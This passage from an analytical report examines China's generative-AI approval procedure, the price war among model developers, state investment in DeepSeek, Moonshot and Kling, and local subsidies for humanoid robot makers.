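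| Local registration | Companies whose product runs on a model that already has a national filing | Local CAC office | 955 (October 2026) |

The first total comes from Pi and colleagues, and the other two come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model needs both the algorithm filing and the national filing.

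### How a model gets approved

The Guangzhou city government explains the national filing in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. A company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own model and submits the results. It also submits its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It gives officials some test accounts with its extra content filters on and others with the filters off, so they can see what the model produces without them.

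The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the model or the paperwork in response to the office's comments and tries again. If it passes, the office sends the application to the national CAC, which does its own review and issues a filing number. A company that fails the national review has to start over. Products that run on someone else's approved model need no security assessment report, which makes local registration much easier.

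ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality, whereas the national filing involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this testing and consultation, so it is unclear what a rejected company could appeal to.

Commercial advisers estimate that the national filing takes three to six months (Tech Jacks Solutions, *CAC Filing System*) and the algorithm filing up to 40 working days (AppInChina, *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*). If they are right, a company that releases a new model every few months may spend much of a model's useful life waiting for approval.

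### What the tests measure

Companies prepare for the tests using the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for approval. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion; discrimination; commercial violations; harm to other people's rights; and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

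A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. Testers also use at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics.

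A company also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". For filtering, it needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. These are mostly fixed costs, which are a larger burden for a start-up than for Tencent. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard, but so did the start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI.

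It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these requirements. CSET's translators doubt that they can enforce the more stringent ones while Chinese companies compete so fiercely, and Pi and colleagues question whether they can verify such detailed submissions. The standard gives the CAC grounds to reject a chatbot that criticises the Party, but it contains no test of a company's capital, owners or business plan, or of how many similar services already exist.

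### The number of approved services

The CAC approved the first eight models in August 2023, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes this late start to heavy regulatory requirements and reports that the list later grew to 117. Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth* reports that it reached 188 after six months in which the CAC approved more than one model a day.

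TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 national filings at the end of June 2026. The total reached 1,245 at the end of October. Local registrations rose much faster over the same period, from 598 to 955. Local offices registered 68 products in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. Most of the recent growth therefore comes from products that use other companies' models.

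These figures count services, and one company can have several. The 5,822 entries in the algorithm register belonged to 3,787 organisations, about three-quarters of which had only one. Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23. Qian examined more than 6,000 filing records for *China's AI Landscape* and called the industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The records support this claim about entry, but they contain only approvals, so they don't show how many companies were refused or never applied because of the procedure.

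### The hundred-model war

By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, according to Wang's article on China's AI bubble. The CAC had not yet approved any of them under the new measures. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were competing with ByteDance, start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax, and dozens of smaller developers. The approval procedure delayed the public release of these models but did not determine who developed them. Public money attracted more developers, since local governments, investors and founders all moved towards the field the central government had made a priority.

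Many of the models were nearly identical, so their developers competed on price. The price of access through an API, which lets other software use a model, fell by more than 90%. Use of models on China's public clouds rose to 536.7 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in the first half of 2025, almost five times the total for all of 2024. Low prices helped customers but were ruinous for developers without another source of income. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

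Wang reports that many developers raised money at lower valuations, moved to other business models or closed. 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025, and Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine. Zhipu and MiniMax survived by raising money on the stock market. Osawa reported in The Information that regulators had cleared both to list in Hong Kong while they were still making losses. In June 2026, *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, included Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, in its count of listed companies.

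The price war did not reduce the Chinese industry to two or three companies. Since the start of 2025, 15 Chinese organisations have published a model of their own with at least 250 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with four American ones. These counts include only models whose parameters are free to download, so they leave out the leading American companies' closed models.

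### Whether the state closed anyone

Wang attributes the closures to shrinking margins and returns, and mentions no order to close a model developer. In the clearest case of enforcement, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023 because they lacked Chinese permits, according to a note by the law firm Han Kun, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). Some of the small companies behind these apps may have closed as a result, but the removal targeted their access to customers. The ban on for-profit tutoring, by contrast, ended a whole line of business by decree.

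The central government tried to restrain the price war that was driving companies out. President Xi Jinping called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, industries signed pledges of self-discipline, and the government proposed amending the Pricing Law to ban sales below cost. Wang sees no meaningful results so far. She mentions a few mergers that the state arranged as part of this campaign but does not link any of them to a model developer.

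Market forces thus determined which developers failed, but the state had influenced how many there were. Guidance funds and local subsidies drew in companies that private investors alone might not have backed, and the buyback clauses in founders' contracts hastened closure when money ran short. The share of closures that these factors explain is unknown.

### Counting births and deaths

Chinese commentators who warn of an AI bubble often point out that about 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, without giving the total number of companies. If the 80,000 came from a population like the 1.4 million AI companies that Beraja and colleagues counted, fewer than 6% closed in that time. That count includes many companies that have little to do with AI, so the closure rate among actual developers may be much higher.

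New companies also outnumber the closed ones. The official growth rate that Lin reported implies that founders registered about 43,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2025, compared with 55,000 in the first half of 2026. Together, that is about 98,000 registrations in two half-years, more than the closures over two full years, even though the total excludes AI companies not classed as generative. The registration and closure counts may define an AI company differently, but they are hard to reconcile with a shrinking industry.

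The number of new Chinese start-ups of all kinds fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to figures from IT Juzi, a Chinese start-up database, that the Financial Times published in 2024. If accurate, this 98% fall would mean that Chinese entrepreneurs had almost stopped founding start-ups. Many commentators blamed the state's crackdown on technology companies.

Start-up databases usually add a company when it raises money or attracts press coverage, which can take years. Suppose founders start 10,000 companies every year, and a database records 5% of them within a year and 50% within six years. It will then show 5,000 companies founded six years ago and 500 founded in the past year, an apparent fall of 90% even though the number founded each year has not changed. A shortage of venture capital makes this distortion worse, because start-ups that raise no money go unrecorded for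 longer.

Venture funding did decline, which probably reduced the number of start-ups that aim to grow quickly on investors' money. IT Juzi's figures cannot show how large this reduction was, because they also reflect the delay in finding new companies. The official company register has no such delay. It recorded about 12.8 million new companies from 2021 to 2024, but these include shops and restaurants as well as technology start-ups.

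### New companies after ChatGPT

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used these 12.8 million registrations to ask whether generative AI leads people to found more companies. They divided China into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres. A cell counted as AI-active if someone there had applied for at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which was true of 10,183 cells, or about 6%. The economists then compared AI-active cells with other cells in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In words, their model is:

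*new companies in a cell in one quarter = the cell's usual level for that season + the effect of its city in that quarter + an extra effect after ChatGPT if the cell is AI-active + error*

The extra effect was about 5.0 companies per cell per quarter. The number of small companies, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan, rose by 7.7, while the number of larger ones fell by 3.1. Across all AI-active cells, this is about 410,000 additional companies, or 6% of all those founded in China after ChatGPT's release. A larger share of founders were starting their first company. New companies also had about 1% fewer shareholders and executives, which is weak evidence that AI replaces human co-founders.

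ChatGPT was officially unavailable in mainland China, and the public had no approved Chinese equivalent until August 2023. Cai and colleagues note that Chinese developers and professionals used ChatGPT through foreign accounts and proxy connections. Entrepreneurs could therefore build on the technology before the CAC approved any service that offered it.

### Could local policy explain the result?

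Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities introduced subsidies for digital start-ups in 2023, as the number of new companies was rising. The city effect in the model removes anything that affected a whole city equally in a given quarter. As a check, the economists also compared each AI-active cell with the five nearest cells that had no AI patents. The extra effect was 4.3 companies, with 6.6 more small ones and 2.6 fewer large ones, which is close to the main result.

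This check does not account for every policy. A technology park that offers free offices is usually in an AI-active cell, while the neighbouring cells get nothing. A city-wide voucher for computing power also helps most where AI companies cluster. Such support should mainly have increased the number of AI developers. However, the increase was much larger among companies that did not develop models, data or computing infrastructure (4.2 per cell) than among those that did (0.8), and it was largest in retail and business services. AI subsidies are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

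A more serious difficulty is that China ended its zero-COVID restrictions in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and shops and restaurants reopened. AI-active cells are mostly in busy urban districts, where a recovery would produce more new companies than in a quiet suburb of the same city. Catering and entertainment are also among the industries that grew. However, cells that were unusually strong in other kinds of patents showed no significant increase, and cells that had been unusually busy before 2019, given their number of AI patents, showed only about a sixth of the effect on small companies. Generative AI probably contributed, but the 6% looks like an upper estimate. Limiting the influence of extreme values reduced the effect from 5.0 companies to between 2.5 and 3.7.

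A change in company law may explain part of the shift towards small companies, because size here is measured by registered capital, the sum that shareholders promise to pay in. The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, gives them five years to pay it, so founders now have a reason to register less. As a result, some companies that would have counted as large now count as small. The shift began before the law, so the law explains at most the later part.

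Cai and colleagues studied companies of every kind, few of which develop AI models. But their results show that starting a company depends little on the CAC. For example, a new retailer that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements does not need the CAC's approval.

### What registration controls

The algorithm filing requires a business licence and proof of employment for the person responsible for the algorithm, so a company must exist before it can apply. The CAC then regulates what the company may offer to the public. A company that skips the procedure risks fines and the removal of its service from app stores, and in extreme cases the people responsible face criminal charges. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates China's rules as covering AI output more completely than any other country's, partly because they require labels on generated content, but finds that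 they do not cover AI agents at all.

The CAC could use this power to limit competition, for example by delaying the applications of companies it disliked. A consumer chatbot cannot legally be offered in China without approval. But the rising number of approvals suggests that the CAC has not tried to keep the industry small, and some local governments reward companies for completing the process. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

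## DeepSeek: a private company that took state money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, when China already had more model developers than customers could use. The company was not on the national AI team, and no guidance fund owned shares in it. Three years later its backers included the National AI fund, two state-owned telecoms operators and some of China's largest private companies.

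### Research paid for by a hedge fund

Liang already owned High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's costs, and DeepSeek took no outside venture capital before 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The fund had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their sale to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek started with computing power that most new competitors could no longer buy legally.

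In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It estimated the cost of the final training run as follows:

*2.788 million chip-hours × an assumed rent of $2 an hour = $5.576 million*

The estimate leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so developing the model cost much more. High-Flyer could evidently afford it. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang had spent years refusing outside money, and in 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not funding. Funding the company himself spared him the reinvestment requirements and redemption clauses that usually come with Chinese venture capital.

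Specific government help in these years is hard to find. DeepSeek could claim the tax breaks open to every qualifying technology company, and it recruited from public universities such as Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek had ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with provincial backing. A technology company in Hangzhou could easily have such ties without any official directing its research. Securities regulators made High-Flyer's business harder in early 2024 by clamping down on computer-driven trading.

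### Official attention after R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. On the same day Liang joined a symposium where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report. Officials must have invited him before R1 set off a fall in American technology shares a week later, so they had probably noticed his earlier models. On 17 February Liang attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs, along with the founders of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

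By then the three state-owned telecoms operators were offering DeepSeek's models on their cloud services, and local governments were installing them. Because anyone can download R1 and run it for free, a city that puts the model on its own servers owes DeepSeek nothing. Most of what the city spends goes to the companies that sell the servers and set up the software. This rapid adoption made DeepSeek famous among officials, but it did not make the company dependent on their orders.

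In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, that High-Flyer was holding their passports, and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. These accounts come from unnamed sources and do not make clear how much the authorities ordered. High-Flyer had its own reasons to keep researchers away from foreign recruiters. If the report of screening is right, officials already had a say in who could approach DeepSeek more than a year before the state owned any of it.

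### How far Huawei's chips were a choice

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after R1 came out, authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the model, which puts less load on the connections between chips. The officials' encouragement seems to have been enough to make DeepSeek try training on Ascend, but not enough to stop it from switching back when the attempt failed.

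DeepSeek plans to build a large Ascend cluster in Inner Mongolia but is still buying Nvidia hardware. Zhao and Zhou, summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, report that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months in which DeepSeek was raising its second funding round. That was more than five times the price in most other countries. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek doubled the size of the round. The entire 105.5 billion yuan would have bought about 7,000 of these servers at the old price and 5,600 at the new one.

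At these prices, a company would have reason to buy Ascend chips to run its models even without official pressure. Training is a better test of that pressure because the Chinese chips were clearly worse for it, and according to the Financial Times, DeepSeek was able to choose Nvidia.

### The June round

In mid-April 2026, reports appeared that DeepSeek was looking for investors at a valuation of $10 billion. By 6 May the reported figure was $45–50 billion, and Fortune named the Big Fund as the lead investor, writing that "the check came from the Chinese government."

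Liang himself, not the Big Fund, was the largest investor when the round closed in June, with about 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The round raised about 51 billion yuan in total. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, gives the main outside contributions as roughly 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its affiliates, and 0.98 billion from the National AI fund. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital also took part.

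Estimates of DeepSeek's value after the round range from 350 to 400 billion yuan. The company register helps to decide between them. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), it shows the National AI fund with about 0.28% of DeepSeek, which matches the lower figure:

*0.98 billion yuan ÷ 350 billion yuan = 0.28%*

The other outside investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 8.52% of the company. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, that stake is worth 29.8 billion, almost exactly what remains of the 51 billion after subtracting Liang's money and the fund's. At 400 billion, it would be worth 34 billion, which is more than the remainder.

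Liang's control depends on this partnership. The investors put their money into an entity that he runs, gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public earlier. The National AI fund was the only exception. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reported in July that it was investing directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

### What a 0.28% stake buys

The fund cannot decide any shareholder vote, because Liang controls nearly all the votes and Chinese company law requires two-thirds to change a company's charter or issue new shares. DeepSeek also did not need the fund's money, since it made up less than 2% of the round.

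Information is a more plausible benefit. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and any shareholder in such a company, however small, may read its minutes and financial reports and ask to inspect its accounts. Tencent and CATL do not have this right by law because they are partners in Liang's partnership, not direct shareholders. The right matters because DeepSeek tells its investors little, as *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports of the second round. But the fund may lose its legal right to see the accounts if DeepSeek lists, because DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, in which shareholders need a 3% stake to inspect the accounts.

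The fund may also have contractual rights beyond its votes. In 2021 a state-owned entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The National AI fund's agreement with DeepSeek is not public, and nobody has reported a board seat or a veto, so for now the stake is better evidence of privileged access than of control.

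The second round valued DeepSeek at about 510 billion yuan before counting the new money, so the fund's first purchase had gained roughly 46% in four months.

### Twice the money in October

In October 2026 DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan and calls the round the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. The investors again bought their shares through a partnership without voting rights.

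State investors supplied 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June. 杨 lists each partner's share. Tencent's 9.57% cost 10 billion yuan, so the partnership raised about 104.5 billion, and the other contributions follow from that:

| Investor | Main business | Owner | Share of the partnership | Approximate sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games | Private | 9.57% | 10.0 |
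| Funds linked to CATL | Batteries | Private | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | Telecoms | Central state | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | Stockbroking | State-controlled | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | Venture capital | Private | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | Insurance | Central state | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | Telecoms | Central state | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Midea | Home appliances | Private | 2.87% | 3.0 |
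| Geely | Cars | Private | 0.96% | 1.0 |

The National AI fund does not appear in the partnership, but Zhao and Zhou report that it invested another 1 billion yuan. According to the register, DeepSeek's new shares make up 17.43% of the company and the partnership holds 17.27%. The remaining 0.16% is what 1 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion, so the fund probably bought its shares directly again and kept its voting rights. With its first stake, which the new shares diluted to 0.23%, the fund would now own about 0.39%.

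The central government partly funded the second round through companies it controls, which supplied most of the state money. It is less clear whether Beijing told them to invest. They may have had commercial reasons, since China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services that run DeepSeek's models, and many private investors wanted shares on the same terms but could not get them.

Some investors bought stakes indirectly, through other funds. Thirteen listed companies invested in Monolith's fund, including a bubble-tea chain and a mining group. One of the 13, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, owns less than 30% of the fund, which holds a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026).

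DeepSeek wanted investors from industry that could help its business, and 杨 reports that some of the internet companies will work with it on products. Its backers cover every stage of AI production: a fund linked to the foundry SMIC, the memory-chip designer GigaDevice, the telecoms operators, which run data centres, and makers of phones, cars and appliances that could use the models. The investors have no votes and do not control one another, so they are not a vertically integrated group despite this range. Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds for an indirect stake of about 4%, and it also develops its own models that compete with DeepSeek's.

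### Moonshot and Kling

The National AI fund bought into two other prominent model developers in mid-2026. In July Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally from company records and press reports, names the fund as lead investor in the round but gives no amount. China Mobile, the Beijing city government's AI fund and a fund under a Shanghai state-owned group had already bought shares in the spring. China Daily described these purchases as a sign that a "national team" was forming around a few AI companies.

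Park goes further, interpreting the Moonshot deal as part of a coordinated state consolidation of Chinese AI. The timing partly supports this, because the fund bought into three leading developers within about three months. But Park also describes the fund as still negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first round, which had already closed in June with Liang as lead investor. Moonshot had originally wanted only $1–2 billion, but its K3 model then attracted far more. The fund led a round that private investors were also eager to join, so it backed a company the market already favoured, much as the science ministry did with its national AI team.

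Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, accepted terms closer to those of an ordinary Chinese start-up. On 31 August the National AI fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14%, which values Kling at roughly 123 billion yuan. Citing Kuaishou's stock exchange filing, 每日经济新闻's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026) reports that the fund also received a repurchase right, a type of redemption clause, as did a Thai-linked investor in the same round. *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* (徐, 2026) reports that the round closed in October at about 19.8 billion yuan, slightly below plan, after a Middle Eastern investor failed to pay on time. Even without special treatment, the fund may be better protected against losses at Kling than at DeepSeek, where no such right is publicly known.

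The fund has been slow to spend its 60 billion yuan. 战投观察 found about 16 investments in 21 months, with known payments of about 5.4 billion, less than a tenth of the total. The real figure is higher because the amount for Moonshot is missing. In October 2026 an MIIT official told reporters that the fund had backed a number of high-quality projects, but did not name any.

### Capture or protection

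DeepSeek can be seen as an independent company that the state captured. Officials courted its founder, reportedly restricted its staff and urged it to use Huawei's chips. State investors then went from contributing nothing to contributing more than a quarter of a funding round within six months. The National AI fund also obtained rights that Tencent could not get for ten times the money.

The funding terms do not fit well with the view that the state has captured DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the second partnership, so he casts its votes. DeepSeek vetted its investors and turned down one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. A state that had captured DeepSeek could have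 changed the structure, and the Big Fund would probably have led the first round, as the press had expected.

The other reading is that Liang gained capital and political protection while keeping control. The evidence for capital and control is strong, but the evidence for protection is thin, because nobody can point to a threat that the state investors averted. TAL's place on the national AI team did not save its tutoring business in 2021. State-owned companies with more than 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek have more to lose than the ministry that gave TAL its title, and may argue harder on DeepSeek's behalf. But they probably could not stop a central leadership that was willing to wipe out the tutoring industry, which was worth far more.

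Liang's control is also a poor guide to what happens when he and the authorities disagree, since no serious disagreement has become public. He may avoid projects he expects officials to dislike, in which case the state would influence DeepSeek without casting a vote. DeepSeek's best-documented departure from an official preference is its return to Nvidia, and there it could show that the officially preferred chips did not work.

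DeepSeek's next step, a stock market listing, will give the central government a more direct hold on the company. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, now also one of its investors, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The June investors cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists first, which requires approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Tencent and CATL therefore cannot sell early unless the regulator approves the listing, while the National AI fund is free to sell.

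## How public money multiplied humanoid robot makers

Unitree, China's best-known maker of humanoid robots, is based in Hangzhou, as is DeepSeek. Humanoid robots have two arms, a head and usually two legs. In November 2023 MIIT published guidelines for the humanoid robot industry. Within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered it, according to Leia Wang. MIIT counted over 140 companies with 330 models at the end of 2025.

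In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups in embodied intelligence raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds, or some 82 million yuan a round. *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung, 2025) cites official estimates that the whole Chinese market for humanoid robots was worth about 2.8 billion yuan in 2024. The comparison is rough because embodied intelligence also covers other robots and their software, but investors were clearly paying for expected future sales.

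### What MIIT asked for

*Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, dates the guidelines to 20 October 2023. MIIT made the nine-page guidelines public on its website on 2 November, Dang reported in the South China Morning Post.

In the guidelines, MIIT expects humanoid robots to change daily life as computers, smartphones and electric vehicles did. It divides the technical work into a "brain" (an AI model that perceives and decides), a "cerebellum" (the software that controls movement) and the limbs. MIIT wanted Chinese companies, by 2025, to mass-produce robots of an internationally advanced standard, secure their supply of key parts and show the robots at work in factories, hazardous places and public services. By 2027, it wanted China to have a secure supply chain and an industry among the best in the world.

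MIIT also wanted the industry to have two or three companies with global influence, a number of smaller specialised ones, and two or three industrial clusters by 2025. It pointed to an existing national manufacturing fund, promised to support the stock market listings of leading companies, and encouraged local governments to write policies suited to their own conditions, but it named no company and set no budget.

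### The cities that moved first

Some local governments acted before MIIT. In April 2023 the city of Beijing asked for comments on a robot plan for 2023 to 2025 that put humanoids ahead of four other product groups. The city wanted 100 little giants (nationally certified small specialist companies) in robotics and 30 billion yuan in robot industry revenue. It also proposed a humanoid robot innovation centre. Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023), published three days after MIIT's guidelines went online, reported that robot makers, parts suppliers and AI developers had already registered the centre as a company.

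Shanghai issued a plan for intelligent robots on 19 October 2023, one day before the date on MIIT's guidelines. Officials in Beijing and Shanghai may have known what MIIT was preparing. Both cities' plans cite earlier national policies on robots in general, so the central government had already made robots a priority, but the city of Beijing chose to concentrate on humanoids before MIIT published anything comparable.

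Other cities followed. Chongqing published a plan for AI and service robots in December 2023, although it presented this as a response to the 2021 national robot plan and its own manufacturing strategy. In April 2025 Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong, adopted a plan to have more than 1,000 companies in the intelligent robot industry and its supply chain by 2027. Dongguan also wanted at least three robot clusters, as many as MIIT had wanted for humanoids nationwide.

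Cheung reviewed 30 national, provincial and city policies on robots and describes the result as a de facto "subsidy race". Jiangsu province offers up to 30 million yuan for a robot innovation centre and Guangdong up to 50 million. Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu, offers research institutions up to 200 million. Cheung thinks some division of labour limits competition between places, with Shanghai focusing on medical robots and Beijing on care for the elderly. But both cities also finance their own makers of general-purpose humanoids.

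### What one company can collect in Beijing

MIIT's certification scheme for small and medium-sized companies has three tiers. Local authorities recognise "innovative" companies, provinces recognise "specialised and sophisticated" ones, and MIIT awards the national title of little giant to companies whose technology fills a gap in a Chinese supply chain. According to Sun and Nye's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*, certified companies can get cash rewards, lower taxes, cheaper bank loans, extra points when they apply for research grants and priority in government purchasing.

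A robot company in Beijing deals mainly with one office, the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The bureau administers the city's part of the little giant system and passes on applications for national research money, such as the "intelligent robots" programme in MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (2025). Sun and Nye find that a humanoid robot maker with little giant status can use over a dozen of the bureau's policy tools at once. They give ceilings for four of them. The table adds these up, first for all four and then for two imaginary companies, in millions of yuan:

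| Programme | Ceiling | Seed-stage start-up | Little giant with a very large project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for half the cost of renting computing power | 30 (research institutes) | – | – |
| Interest subsidy on loans for strategic projects above 1 billion yuan | 50 a year for three years | – | 150 |
| Grant for seed and angel-stage companies | 10 | 10 | – |
| Reward for first trials of new robots | 0.5 per product, 2 per company | 2 | 2 |
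| **Total** | **192** | **12** | **152** |

No company could collect all 192 million yuan (about $27 million), because the programmes are for different applicants. The start-up's 12 million would pay twelve engineers 500,000 yuan a year for two years, which could decide whether the company gets started. However, the city can convert the 10-million grant into shares. Both companies could also receive computing vouchers, but the 30-million ceiling applies to research institutes.

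The little giant's total depends almost entirely on the interest subsidy. A loan of 1 billion yuan at 3% costs 30 million a year in interest, so the subsidy would not reach its ceiling of 50 million even if the city paid all the interest. Few robot makers have projects this large. Unitree, the market leader, budgeted 624 million yuan for its new factory. A little giant without a billion-yuan project gets the 2 million for trials, a reward if it raises money through a special section of Beijing's equity market, and perhaps several million from two central programmes for little giants.

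Public investors can offer much more. The Shougang Fund, which the city set up with the state-owned steelmaker Shougang, manages about 100 billion yuan. In 2024 it joined an early funding round for Galbot, a Beijing robot company that investors valued at $3 billion by late 2025.

Unitree, a successful little giant, received 32 million yuan in government grants between 2022 and September 2025, according to its accounts. That equals roughly 1.4% of its revenue from 2023 to 2025, which was about 2.25 billion yuan. Its tax breaks were larger, at 76 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 alone, but these mostly reward companies that already have sales and research spending. Sun and Nye write that Unitree owes its success partly to the state's system of support. The grants alone are too small to explain much of that success, but they don't include state investment or purchases by public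 bodies.

### Shanghai and Hangzhou

Shanghai offers computing vouchers and up to $7.3 million (about 50 million yuan) for a single research project in embodied intelligence. The largest grant would be four times the Beijing start-up's total. As in Beijing, share purchases can far exceed grants. Fourier Intelligence, a Shanghai robot maker, raised nearly $120 million from state investors, and the city's state-owned investment company also backed its local rival AgiBot.

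Hangzhou focuses on helping companies go public. In 2025 the city's financial regulator named 315 companies to prepare for a stock market listing, and state funds invest in such companies before they list. Deep Robotics, another Hangzhou robot maker, raised $73 million from investors including a central state fund, a Zhejiang provincial fund and the Beijing Robotics Industry Investment Fund. The Beijing fund invested in a competitor of Beijing's own robot companies, so a company can draw on more than one city's budget.

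Between January and March 2026, embodied intelligence companies raised over 30 billion yuan in 210 funding rounds. The number of rounds was close to the quarterly average for the first nine months of 2025, but the average round had grown from 82 million to about 143 million yuan. Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou accounted for 146 of the 210 rounds. These figures do not separate public from private money.

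### When a city also buys the robots

Many robot makers have few customers. Local governments have helped create some customers by funding data-collection centres, where people guide robots through tasks such as folding clothes and record the movements. Developers need these recordings because the internet has plenty of text for training chatbots but very little data on how much force a hand needs to lift an egg.

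*China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes joint ventures in which local governments could provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment. An unnamed source close to investors in the industry said the ventures, along with data-collection centres, had brought some robot companies significant revenue.

Suppose a city puts 85 million yuan and a robot maker puts 15 million into a joint venture, which then spends 60 million on the company's robots. After subtracting its own contribution, the company has 45 million to cover the cost of making the robots. Because it owns only a small part of the venture, it can record nearly all of the 60 million as sales to an outside customer.

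The effect on the company's valuation can be much larger, because investors often value young companies at a multiple of their revenue:

*added valuation = revenue from the venture × the multiple investors use*

In June 2025 investors valued Unitree at 12.7 billion yuan, about 32 times its 2024 revenue. At a multiple of 20, the 60 million yuan of sales would add 1.2 billion yuan to the robot maker's valuation, fourteen times what the city paid. If a city fund owns shares in the company, those shares would gain value too. The sales can also help the company meet the revenue requirements for a stock market listing.

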